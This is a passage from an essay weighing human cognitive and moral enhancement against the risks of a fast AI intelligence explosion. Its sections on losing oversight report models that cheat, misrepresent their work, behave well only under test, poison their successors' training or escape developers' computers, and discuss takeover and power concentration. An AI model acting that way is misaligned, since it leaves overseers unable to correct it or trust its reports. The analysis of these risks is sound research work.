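Harris attacks the first claim most fiercely. Persson and Savulescu had pointed to the student who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. The killings took a couple of minutes, and they wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time. Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all. Vaccination has saved far more people by eradicating smallpox.

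Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save that many. They note that smallpox killed 300 million people in the last century, and that eradicating it took a ten-year programme covering every country. Releasing the virus at major airports would be quicker and require less medical knowledge.

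They are right about how often the opportunities arise, but their second argument is weaker. They compare a life to a house of cards, because removing one card brings it down while many cards have to stay in place to keep it standing. They argue that a killer therefore takes away a person's whole future, while a rescuer deserves credit for only part of it, since the person will need many other things to stay alive. But they define a benefit as making someone better off than that person would have been without the action. By that definition, rescuing a drowning woman of 40 who then lives to 80 gives her 40 years, the same number a killer would have taken.

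The argument only requires defences to fail occasionally against an attack that nobody can undo, so it doesn't need such a general claim. Persson and Savulescu use the term Ultimate Harm for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They point out that no one can do as much good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Harris would find this hard to deny, since he himself writes that there is no such thing as ensuring safety.

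### The cost of holding back

The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton mainly attacks the last claim, that enhancement makes matters worse. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton replies that the prize is small only for people who already live well, and that those who struggle with disease or failed harvests have much more to gain.

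Not enhancing people's intelligence may also be dangerous. Fenton suggests that smarter scientists and economists might find a way to limit climate change that people would otherwise find too late. Savulescu and Persson think rich countries already have the technology and money to deal with it, and lack only the political will. But if clean energy were cheaper, voters would have to give up less, so the will they already have might be enough.

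Persson and Savulescu answered Fenton by defending the special weight they give to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. But a slight chance that slower science would leave people defenceless against a new disease deserves the same weight, so their answer doesn't settle the matter.

Fenton also describes a dilemma. Biological moral enhancement would require major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would help to produce. Continuing the research gives dangerous people new means of destruction, but stopping it removes the hope of making them less dangerous.

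Moral enhancement could take decades to develop, longer to give to everyone, and longer still to find out whether it worked. Harris adds that during the wait, people would keep dying from causes that faster science might have prevented.

Persson and Savulescu say that they never proposed waiting. They had called progress worse "in one respect", not worse overall, and they ask why people can't have both kinds of enhancement, with some of the faster science going into moral enhancement. But some of their own statements support the stronger reading, that progress is worse overall. The 2008 paper called the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole", according to *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, a critique by the science journalist Ronald Bailey. And in 2011 Persson and Savulescu said that progress may have become worse overall about half a century earlier, when it first provided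 the means of Ultimate Harm, and may remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

Their later position resolves Fenton's dilemma but leaves little of the case against cognitive enhancement. If moral enhancement is urgent and needs better science, cognitive enhancement would help achieve it, even though it also adds to the danger.

### Would better reasoning make people better?

Another reply concerns the third claim, that a few people will always want to cause mass destruction. If clearer thinking made people less likely to want this, cognitive enhancement would reduce the danger by reducing the number of such people.

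Harris thinks moral improvement consists largely of better reasoning. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs and careless generalisations, which education can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing racism over the last hundred years. He also doubts that a drug could remove bad hostility without removing good hostility, such as a strong aversion to a torturer.

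Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but say that knowing what is right is not enough. Harris himself admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. They take the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as a sign that hostility to outsiders can persist in societies that seem tolerant. They also give paedophilia as an example of a problem that reasoning alone doesn't fix. Hormone treatment lowers paedophiles' sex drive, and so the risk that they will abuse children, and Persson and Savulescu say no form of cognitive enhancement works as well.

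Neither side's remedy clearly fits the people in the table. Someone who plans a massacre may sincerely believe that the world deserves to end, and stronger motivation to act on their principles would make them more dangerous. Later in the debate, Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, stresses this difference between improving people's morality and motivating them to follow the morality they already have. Persson and Savulescu avoid part of this problem because they specifically want more altruism and a stronger sense of justice. But people can also commit terrible violence out of concern for their own group.

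Bailey argues that societies have become less violent as they have become cleverer. The English murder rate fell from about 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6, while Western incomes have risen nearly 60-fold since the year 1000. Wars between countries also became rarer as IQ scores rose. Persson and Savulescu accept that modern societies are much less violent than tribal ones, but say that weapons have become so much more powerful that a single outbreak of violence could now be catastrophic.

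If the willingness to cause a catastrophe also fell 40-fold, but the number of people able to cause one rose from 1,000 to a million, the yearly risk in the earlier calculation would still rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%. Bailey's evidence also doesn't show that higher intelligence caused the decline in violence, since states, courts and trade changed over the same centuries.

People can cause harm by mistake as well as through malice. Harris quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. A careless researcher could accidentally release a dangerous virus, and cognitive enhancement might prevent that. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is dangerous too. They say moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, but don't claim that it would be sufficient.

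### Can anyone separate the two kinds of enhancement?

The 2008 argument assumes that people could pursue moral enhancement while holding back cognitive enhancement. Carter and Gordon deny this in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They define cognitive enhancement as aiming at a flourishing mind, which takes more than knowledge. In one of their examples, Derek memorises sports statistics until he can no longer make sensible decisions about his daily life. He knows a lot but lacks wisdom, so his mind isn't flourishing. If a wicked person can't be wise, as most writers on wisdom assume, then full cognitive enhancement would also make people morally better.

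Improving emotions such as compassion and anger would also mean improving people's thinking, because these emotions involve judgements, for example that somebody is suffering or has done wrong.

This argument is convincing about the ideal of a good mind, but it doesn't make any particular pill safer. A drug that greatly improved a weapon designer's memory would fall short of Carter and Gordon's ideal and still be dangerous. Their definition of wisdom is also open to dispute. They note that the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb, whom they cite on the subject, doesn't accept that wisdom and wickedness are incompatible.

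Their practical advice is more useful. They suggest dropping the two labels and asking what each enhancement would do, for example whether it would lead people to treat one another better or worse, or make destructive technology more likely. A drug that improved self-control might do well on such questions, whichever label it had.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), keep the distinction and try to escape Fenton's dilemma by enhancing people in two stages:

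1. Only researchers who are developing moral enhancement get cognitive enhancement, after psychological screening.
2. Once moral enhancement is safe and effective, anyone may have it, but only those who have accepted it may also have cognitive enhancement.

They consider the danger that one of the researchers is evil. They argue that people who want to destroy humanity are very rare, so a small, screened group is unlikely to include one. They admit that the drugs might leak to the public, but think this is a smaller risk than having no moral enhancement.

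A leak seems likely if the drugs are pills, because many healthy people already take prescription stimulants. A more basic weakness of the proposal is that restricting who takes a drug doesn't restrict who uses the discoveries it helps to produce. A person who refused both enhancements could still read about a new way to make a virus. Persson and Savulescu's second claim is about this spread of dangerous knowledge, which would continue without any drugs.

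Voluntary moral enhancement would also miss some of the people who most need it. Suppose it made everyone who took it 90% less dangerous. If all the million capable people took it, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to 9.5%. If those who refused accounted for half the danger, however few they were, the risk would fall only to 42%. This is the best reason for making moral enhancement compulsory, but Gordon and Ragonese reject compulsion because it would violate people's right to decide what happens to their own bodies.

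### Does moral enhancement exist?

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defines moral enhancement as any change that can be expected to leave a person with morally better motives, a definition that started much of this debate. Carter and Gordon list several drugs that writers have proposed for this purpose, including the hormone oxytocin, some antidepressants and propranolol, which doctors prescribe for heart problems.

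Oxytocin became the best-known candidate after a 2005 trial in which people took it as a nasal spray and played a trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* (2021) describes the game. An investor gives some money to a second player, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to give back. Investors gave more after taking oxytocin.

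Other researchers could not repeat the result reliably. By 2015 six attempts had failed, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2022 review. A senior author on the original trial then helped to plan a large new one, with the method of analysis fixed in advance. The team concluded in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, measured trust differently, by how securely people closed an envelope containing their private information. An earlier study using this test had found a very large effect. Their two attempts to repeat it ruled out a large effect, but were too small to rule out a small one.

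The 2021 study still found a link with trust in some participants. A subgroup finding like this needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because researchers who test enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

The evidence that oxytocin increases empathy is also weak. In an early trial with 30 people, it raised the average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes from about 26 to 27 out of 36. But a later meta-analysis, cited in the 2021 study, found no effect on this test.

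Even a reliable increase in trust might not be a moral improvement, since it would also help swindlers. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2024 review, cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust in members of a person's own group but not in outsiders. Persson and Savulescu think human morality already favours people's own groups too much.

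Savulescu and Persson offer other reasons to think biology could help. Identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice. Women are on average more empathetic and less physically violent than men, so Savulescu and Persson suggest making men in general more like the men who resemble women in these respects. But a trait can have a biological basis without anyone knowing how to change it safely. The pair said in 2012 that the research was only beginning and might never succeed.

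### Freedom and disagreement

Harris holds that a choice is virtuous only if the person was free to choose badly. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu reply that if causes in the brain fully determine our choices and we are free anyway, moral enhancement only changes which choices those causes produce. If instead we are free because nothing fully determines our choices, moral enhancement can't fully determine them either, so people remain free to resist it. They add that a kind person who finds cruelty unthinkable is no less free than someone who is often tempted to be cruel.

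That works better for someone who chooses the treatment than for someone whose government imposes it. Savulescu and Persson have imagined a "God machine" that would intervene in people's decisions only when they chose to act immorally. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects in *Better living through chemistry* that even people who never triggered the machine could be unfree, because others would hold power over them. He also thinks governments or others would be much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good. If he is right, compulsory moral enhancement could help a dictator stay in power.

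A related problem is who would design the programme. The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) points out that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu say, their flaws will also affect the policies they write. Savulescu and Persson admit the difficulty, but think the situation is desperate enough to justify the risk.

People also disagree about what counts as better. Carter and Gordon cite two studies of the drug propranolol. In one, it reduced unconscious racial bias, which most people would welcome. In the other, it reduced utilitarian judgement, the readiness to accept some harm for a greater benefit. A utilitarian would call that a moral decline, while someone who thinks harming the innocent is always wrong might call it progress.

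*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, a 2017 paper, proposes a definition that most ethical views could accept. An intervention counts as moral enhancement if it makes people more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation, and no less likely in any other. This is a sensible minimum, but a drug that increased concern only for a person's own group would meet it as long as concern for outsiders didn't fall, and might still make wars worse. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found extreme polarisation and no consensus on any relevant aspect of the subject.

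### Does the argument need strong enhancement?

The case for moral enhancement doesn't depend on smart drugs working. Bailey quotes a warning from the 2008 paper that with "traditional means alone", such as education, a single person might soon be able to wipe out all life on Earth.

The case against cognitive enhancement depends much more on how strong the enhancement is. If a pill made every researcher 3% more productive, the earlier growth calculation implies that science would end up about eight months ahead. A weapon and the vaccine against it might then both appear in early 2040 instead of late 2040.

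A small gain in average IQ could have a larger effect on the number of very able people. Suppose that only people with an IQ above 145 could develop a weapon of mass destruction. If everyone gained three points, their share of the population would rise from one in 740 to about one in 390. In the first row of the table, this would nearly double the yearly risk, from 0.1% to 0.19%, but it would also nearly double the number of people able to work on defences. Existing drugs have not been shown to improve general reasoning, and developing a weapon also takes training, materials and secrecy. According to Bailey, average American IQ scores rose by 22 points between 1932 and 2002, so a three-point gain would equal about one more decade of that rise.

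People far beyond today's range of intelligence could be more dangerous, because they might invent weapons that nobody else could. Only the stronger genetic methods might produce such people, and they would take decades to grow up. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, say that such radical changes may not be feasible, but that enhancement within the normal range could still transform human life.

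The same could apply to moral enhancement. If willingness to commit mass murder were distributed like IQ, lowering it by a fifth of a standard deviation across the population would cut the number of people above today's one-in-a-million level by nearly two-thirds. But the drug would have to work as well on those people as on everyone else, and they would have to take it.

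## Would an AI-driven explosion be disastrous?

The last step of the argument is that an intelligence explosion would be a disaster. People who believe this often combine the claim that AI far more capable than humans is dangerous with the claim that the danger comes from reaching it quickly. If the danger comes only from the AI's capability, slower progress would merely postpone the disaster, but if it comes only from speed, the same machines would do little harm if they arrived gradually. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) similarly separates common beliefs about superintelligence into a view of where AI is heading and a view about speed and scale, either of which a person can accept without the other.

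Nobody has data on a transition like this, so the case for expecting disaster rests mostly on arguments that speed would make it harder to notice faulty AI and easier for one government or company to get far ahead of the others. But slow progress could also end badly, and in the meantime people would go on dying of diseases that better AI might help to cure.

### Two years or forty

One way to tell whether speed causes a harm is to compare two imaginary worlds that end up with the same AI, which can do everything people can do and does most of it far better. One gets there in two years. The other takes forty, with progress spread evenly. (A world that waited 38 years and then had an explosion would count as fast.) If a harm is equally likely in both worlds, it comes from what the machines can do. If it is more likely in the two-year world, speed is at least part of the cause.

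Job losses are a clear case where speed matters. A 35-year-old lawyer whose work disappears within two years loses most of a career. If the change took forty years, the same lawyer could retire on time, while fewer and fewer students chose law. But a dictator with an army of perfectly obedient robots would be just as hard to overthrow whether the robots took two years to develop or forty. Many other harms depend partly on speed, because research could speed up far more than public decisions do.

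Speed also affects who has to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that in a very fast transition, whoever has the first powerful AI controls the whole process. A sensible team could then do everything right without persuading any government. In a slower transition, many companies and countries would have powerful AI, so public policy would matter more. The article also includes a reply from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that progress may not look gradual at the time, even if it looks smooth on a graph afterwards. People in the forty-year world could therefore still be taken by surprise.

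### Losing oversight

Chan and colleagues describe two routes to disaster that involve more than a lack of time. In one, people lose control of AI development. As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. They could use AI systems to check other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

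Today's models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. People who supervise the work closely can catch some of this. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could "poison" the development of its successors. Suppose a model tends to make its work look successful instead of making it succeed. If it writes the training examples for the next model and marks that model's answers, it may reward the same tendency. It may also help write the tests meant to reveal the problem.

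Faster development leaves less time to find flaws in each model, as a rough calculation illustrates. If training a new model takes three months, two years allow eight generations. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that nobody notices. The chance that at least one of the eight has such a flaw is then 34%. If the forty-year world also had eight generations, people could test and use each one for five years before it helped to build the next. If that reduced the chance of an unnoticed serious flaw to 0.5% per generation, the chance of at least one in eight generations would fall to 4%.

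But extra time helps only if people can use it to find the flaw. A model might behave well whenever it could be under test, in which case five years of testing might reveal no more than three months did. The risk would then be 34% in both worlds. Slow progress could even make one part of the problem worse. After two years, most of the engineers who once built AI by hand would still be at work, but after forty they would have retired, and their replacements might never have done the job without AI.

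The problem can arise before superintelligence. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

More capable systems might keep running outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. Chan and colleagues say that, at the extreme, humanity could end up marginalised or extinct. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the expectation of such an outcome the extinction doctrine. Its central claim is that superintelligence will arrive before the methods of controlling it are ready. This claim is about speed as well as capability, because if the methods need thirty more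 years of work, they will be ready in time only in the forty-year world. The extra time won't help if no method can work.

### When one side can out-think the rest

The other route to disaster is that one group gets too much power. Courts and legislatures restrain governments, and countries restrain one another, but according to Chan and colleagues this works only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than the rest. A country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Officials or executives with secret access to the best AI could use it to manipulate the people meant to hold them in check.

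Amadori and colleagues explain why some experts expect even a small lead to become permanent. The first country or company to automate AI research could keep widening its lead over rivals, then develop weapons that make resistance hopeless. Examples include huge swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defences good enough to stop nuclear missiles.

A fixed delay becomes more serious when progress is fast. In the forty-year world, a rival four months behind has less than 1% of the distance still to cover when the leader arrives. In the two-year world, the same rival has a sixth of the distance left. To be as close behind as in the forty-year world, it would have to copy each advance within about six days.

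That is very fast, but copying software can be much quicker than inventing it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones. They think this kind of spread could preserve some checks on power. Progress in fields that favour defenders might also make the world more stable. And a lead in software doesn't produce weapons immediately, because somebody still has to build them.

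A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI might attack first, even if the advantage would never have appeared. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls a sudden break in society caused by people expecting advanced AI a "social singularity". He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A short timetable would make such a panic more likely, because leaders would have less time to check what their rivals were doing.

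Some of the danger comes from what AI could do, regardless of how quickly it develops. A ruler with permanently loyal AI soldiers and officials would not need human support, though slower progress would allow more time to ban them.

These two routes to disaster are partly alternatives. People can use AI to rule the world only if they can keep it under control. Better methods of control would therefore reduce the danger from the machines but make it matter more who owns them.

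### Can slow change end just as badly?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if there is no intelligence explosion and no AI system tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people, the paper argues, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that could do without people.

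| Part of society | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages on what they want | AI does the work, so less money passes through people's hands |
| Culture | Ideas survive only if people adopt them and pass them on | AI creates and spreads ideas, including ones that harm people |
| State | Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI profits pay for AI officials and AI weapons |

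Governments that relied on AI might come to resemble states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Competition would push other governments in the same direction, since a country that insisted on human officials and officers could fall behind one that used AI. Companies would face the same pressure.

The loss might be hard to see at first. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 6%, workers as a group would earn as much as before but have far less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, so that even necessities became unaffordable.

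A government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Owning shares might not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues borrow another writer's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

A gradual loss of control to AI could take less than forty years. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The figure is a personal judgement, and the argument is least developed in explaining how losing influence would lead to extinction.

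Jedlička objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses a trend, such as protest movements. In his view, a technology only creates options, and people still decide whether to take them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion. Opponents would also lose bargaining power over time, because a strike wouldn't hurt employers who didn't need the workers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while people were still needed. In the forty-year world it would have much longer to do so, but people might find it harder to agree that any particular year was an emergency.

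Noah Smith doubts whether an explosion matters. In a preface to Naam's article, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. On this view, an explosion in 2027 would only hasten the arrival of machines that people will have to live with by 2040 anyway. Yet Smith says in his November essay that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow progress to prevent an explosion.

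Smith's point is a good reason to think that disproving an explosion would not make AI safe. Robot armies and dependent citizens would be problems in 2040 too. But the date still matters for harms that depend on speed. Fourteen years, unlike one, would be enough to train a generation of AI inspectors or stock every hospital with protective equipment.

### The case for a good outcome

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets the risks of AI against the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, about 2.4 billion people would die in the 38 years between advanced AI's arrival in the fast world and in the slow one. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Chan and colleagues also expect an explosion to bring cures forward by years or decades, along with new technologies such as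 assembling materials atom by atom.

Faster progress would save fewer than 2.4 billion lives, because medicine couldn't prevent some of those deaths and the forty-year world would find many cures along the way. Clinical trials would delay the benefits in both worlds, but wouldn't necessarily remove the fast world's head start.

Bostrom calculates how much risk this might justify. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400. If the choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

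His assumptions give a lower figure if the choice is between AI in two years and AI in forty. With a constant risk of death, a person alive in two years would have about a 39% chance of surviving another 38 years without AI. Waiting would therefore give that person an average of about 566 more years of life, if the eventual AI was perfectly safe. Going fast would give an average of 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't cause extinction, which is better if the risk of extinction is below about 60%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, going fast would be better only if the risk was below about 20%.

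These limits are averages, so a few enormously long lives can outweigh many early deaths. Someone who valued the first extra century much more than the tenth would accept less risk. The calculation also counts only people alive today, not all the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom stresses in an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves out other important factors. Still, his argument shows that a slow route is not automatically the safe one for people who are old or ill now.

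AI could also help make itself safe. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. However, human researchers would have twenty times as long to study each kind of model in the forty-year world. To make up for this, AI would have to make safety research about twenty times as productive in the fast world. People would also have to be able to check the results without relying on the systems whose safety was in doubt.

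Progress one field at a time would also give society some practice. Naam argues that narrow superintelligence is already here, and AI that excels at mathematics has not made governments helpless. But a machine that is superhuman only at breaking into computers could do great damage.

Physical constraints would also slow an explosion, for example because factories need specialised materials. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that the driverless-car company Waymo spent over a decade teaching its cars to drive before opening a fully driverless service to the public. Its cars now have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and Skorburg thinks this protects against a sudden takeover for now. But the same unreliability could contribute to a slower disaster, because he expects companies to close the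 gap partly by rebuilding human work around AI, and he worries about that more than about a rebellion.

Ray Kurzweil's more radical hope is that people will merge with the technology. The superintelligent beings would then be people, or at least their continuation, so there would be no separate race of machines to fear. But brain implants require surgery and long trials, so in the two-year world the machines would almost certainly become superintelligent first. Forty years might be enough for people to keep up. Even then, the biological part of a merged mind might contribute as little as the human in a modern chess team. Merging also would not make anyone kind, unless Pearce is right that greater intelligence brings greater empathy.

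### What each side would have to show

Someone who thinks speed itself would be disastrous has to show that more time would produce better control. Researchers could test part of this by planting flaws in AI models and giving teams different amounts of time to find them. If teams with a year found far more than teams with a month, that would be a strong reason to slow down. If both found almost none, the models' capability would be the greater worry, and delay would help only if researchers used it to invent better methods.

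How quickly rivals catch up as AI progress accelerates would help to test the claim about power. If their lag shrank from four months to a few weeks, that would suggest that checks on power could survive. If the lag stayed at four months while models improved several times as fast, the leader's advantage would be growing.

Besides listing benefits, optimists have to show that AI speeds up safety research at least as much as research that makes AI more powerful, and that people can trust the results. They also have to explain why those who control the machines would share the cures and the wealth. Bostrom's calculation assumes that everyone alive gets the longer life.

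The argument about gradual disempowerment needs evidence that people lose influence when others no longer need their work, and that laws and protest can't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of companies' major decisions that AI makes, and whether elections still change what governments do. If AI's share of the work rose steeply while voters kept their influence, the argument would look much weaker.

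## Should the change be slowed, hastened or put in a different order?

People who fear an intelligence explosion can try to slow it down, get through it quickly, or arrange for something else to come first. Nick Bostrom compared these choices in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), before anyone had to make them. By the end of November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for limits on the pace of AI.

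A delay of a few months or years looks worthwhile if it makes AI even slightly safer. Waiting for biological enhancement to produce more capable people is much harder to justify, because it would take decades and every major country would have to wait. The proposed limits on AI are still vague, and nobody outside the companies can enforce them yet.

### Risks that build up and risks that come once

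Bostrom begins by imagining a universal accelerator, a device that speeds up everything. If research, debates, wars and thoughts all went twice as fast, the same events would follow in the same order and nobody would notice a difference. Acceleration therefore matters only when some things speed up more than others.

He then imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down large-scale change, such as new technologies and forms of government, while everyday life goes on at its normal pace. If the lever is pulled forwards, people see several eras in one lifetime, and if it is pulled back, many generations pass between one era and the next. Whether anyone should pull it forwards depends on the kind of danger humanity faces.

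A state risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Asteroid strikes are an example, and so is nuclear war for as long as rival countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk arises once, during a transition. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Building the first superintelligence may carry a step risk. If it went well, the superintelligence could help end many state risks.

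Suppose the state risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is the same every year. The total over several years is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

The table compares a civilisation that takes a century to reach safety with one that takes a decade.

| Yearly state risk | Total over a century | Total over a decade | Saved by going fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
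| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 points |
| 1% | 63.4% | 9.6% | 53.8 points |

If waiting carries a risk of 0.1% a year, going fast is better unless haste adds more than about 8.5 percentage points to the step risk. At 0.01% a year, that threshold falls below one point, and a rushed project would probably add more than that.

Most real proposals concern a much shorter delay. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, ten extra years add one percentage point of risk. If the step risk is 10%, the delay reduces the total danger as long as people use it to bring the step risk below 9.1%. Bostrom judged state risks low enough that a decade's delay would add little danger. He concluded that speed matters mainly because it affects how well prepared people are when they reach the step.

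The state risk could rise during the wait, though. In the earlier calculation about dangerous individuals, 10,000 people able to cause a catastrophe produced a yearly risk of 1%. If AI had already given that many people the means, a ten-year pause would carry almost ten percentage points of risk instead of one. An earlier pause would carry less risk, but one that came too early would be wasted, because researchers would not yet have the advanced models they need to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tends to favour moving quickly at first and slowing down for the last stage.

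### Would smarter people be better prepared?

Cognitive enhancement would speed up the changes controlled by Bostrom's hypothetical lever, because cleverer people would invent dangerous things sooner. They would have less time to prepare for superintelligence, but would use that time better.

Bostrom thought the balance depended on how people solve the problem they face. If they have to learn from experience, calendar time matters most. Countries might need many decades to learn to live without war, however clever their citizens were. If the problem calls for foresight and careful reasoning, intelligence matters more. He thought alignment was the second kind, because people might get only one attempt with a superintelligence, whereas developers can make AI more capable by trial and error. He therefore expected enhancement to help AI safety more than AI capability, and judged it desirable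 on balance.

Enhancement might have to speed up safety research much more than AI research. Suppose that at the present pace superintelligence is 20 years away and reliable alignment is 25 years away. If enhancement makes both kinds of research 10% faster, they take 18.2 and 22.7 years, and superintelligence still comes first. For alignment to come first, safety research would have to speed up by more than 25% relative to AI research. If AI research became 10% faster, safety research would have to become more than 37.5% faster.

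Bostrom's reason for expecting such a difference has weakened since 2014. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on existing models, so, like research on making AI more capable, it needs computing power and accumulated experience as well as insight.

### Does the order matter?

Bostrom generally advises holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a strategy he calls differential technological development. Changing the order in which technologies arrive can lower the total risk even if nobody makes any of them safer.

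Suppose superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology each carry a one-time risk of 10% when they arrive, but an aligned superintelligence could cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 19%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 10.9%. Bostrom preferred superintelligence first for roughly this reason. He also thought nanotechnology might make AI more dangerous by providing faster computers.

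The same reasoning can favour enhancing people before anyone builds superintelligence, since more competent people might get through the AI transition more safely. Persson and Savulescu would also want moral enhancement early. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on developing more capable AI. They suggest using the delay to augment human intelligence, so that much cleverer people could work on alignment.

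Vinge considered a similar route in 1993 and found it frightening. One of his readers warned that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. That hope applies less well to today's AI, which learns from enormous amounts of human writing and could pick up human rivalry from it.

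Enhanced people might also build dangerous AI sooner. They would choose their own careers, and AI companies can pay far more than most safety organisations. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by keeping the ban in force while the enhanced people work, but their plan then depends more on the ban than on the enhancement.

The worst difficulty is timing. A child from an embryo chosen today would be 13 in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, and only three in 2030, Patel's date. Embryo selection would add only a few IQ points on average, far less than Yudkowsky and Soares think is needed. A method that worked on adults would be much quicker, but nobody has one that produces large gains.

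Enhancing people before building superintelligence would require a halt of at least 25 years. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, waiting that long would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk. If the step risk of building superintelligence were 10%, the enhanced people would have to bring it below 7.7% to make up for the wait. Someone who thinks superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone would find the wait well worth the added risk. But the halt would have to hold for all 25 years, and one country that secretly broke it could undo the plan.

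### How does medicines law treat enhancement drugs?

Medicines law slows the pharmaceutical route further, because a company has to develop an enhancement drug as a treatment for some illness. Before licensing it, regulators weigh its benefits against its side effects in people with that illness.

The licence limits what a company can advertise more than what a doctor can prescribe. Doctors in the United States and Britain may prescribe a licensed drug for a purpose outside its licence, although they take on more responsibility for the decision. Anyone can buy caffeine, but American law controls methylphenidate, amphetamine and modafinil. It puts the first two in the strictest category open to ordinary prescription, because of the risk of abuse, and modafinil in a less strict one.

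Bostrom and Roache criticised this focus on disease in *Smart Policy* because it discourages companies from developing drugs for healthy people. Users also learn little about long-term effects, because nobody has to run the trials. Changing the law could produce better evidence and perhaps better drugs. But each drug would take about ten years, so the change would do little to put enhanced people ahead of AI.

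### Why are AI companies talking about slowing down?

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in its own development, and that there had been an incident involving agents at OpenAI.

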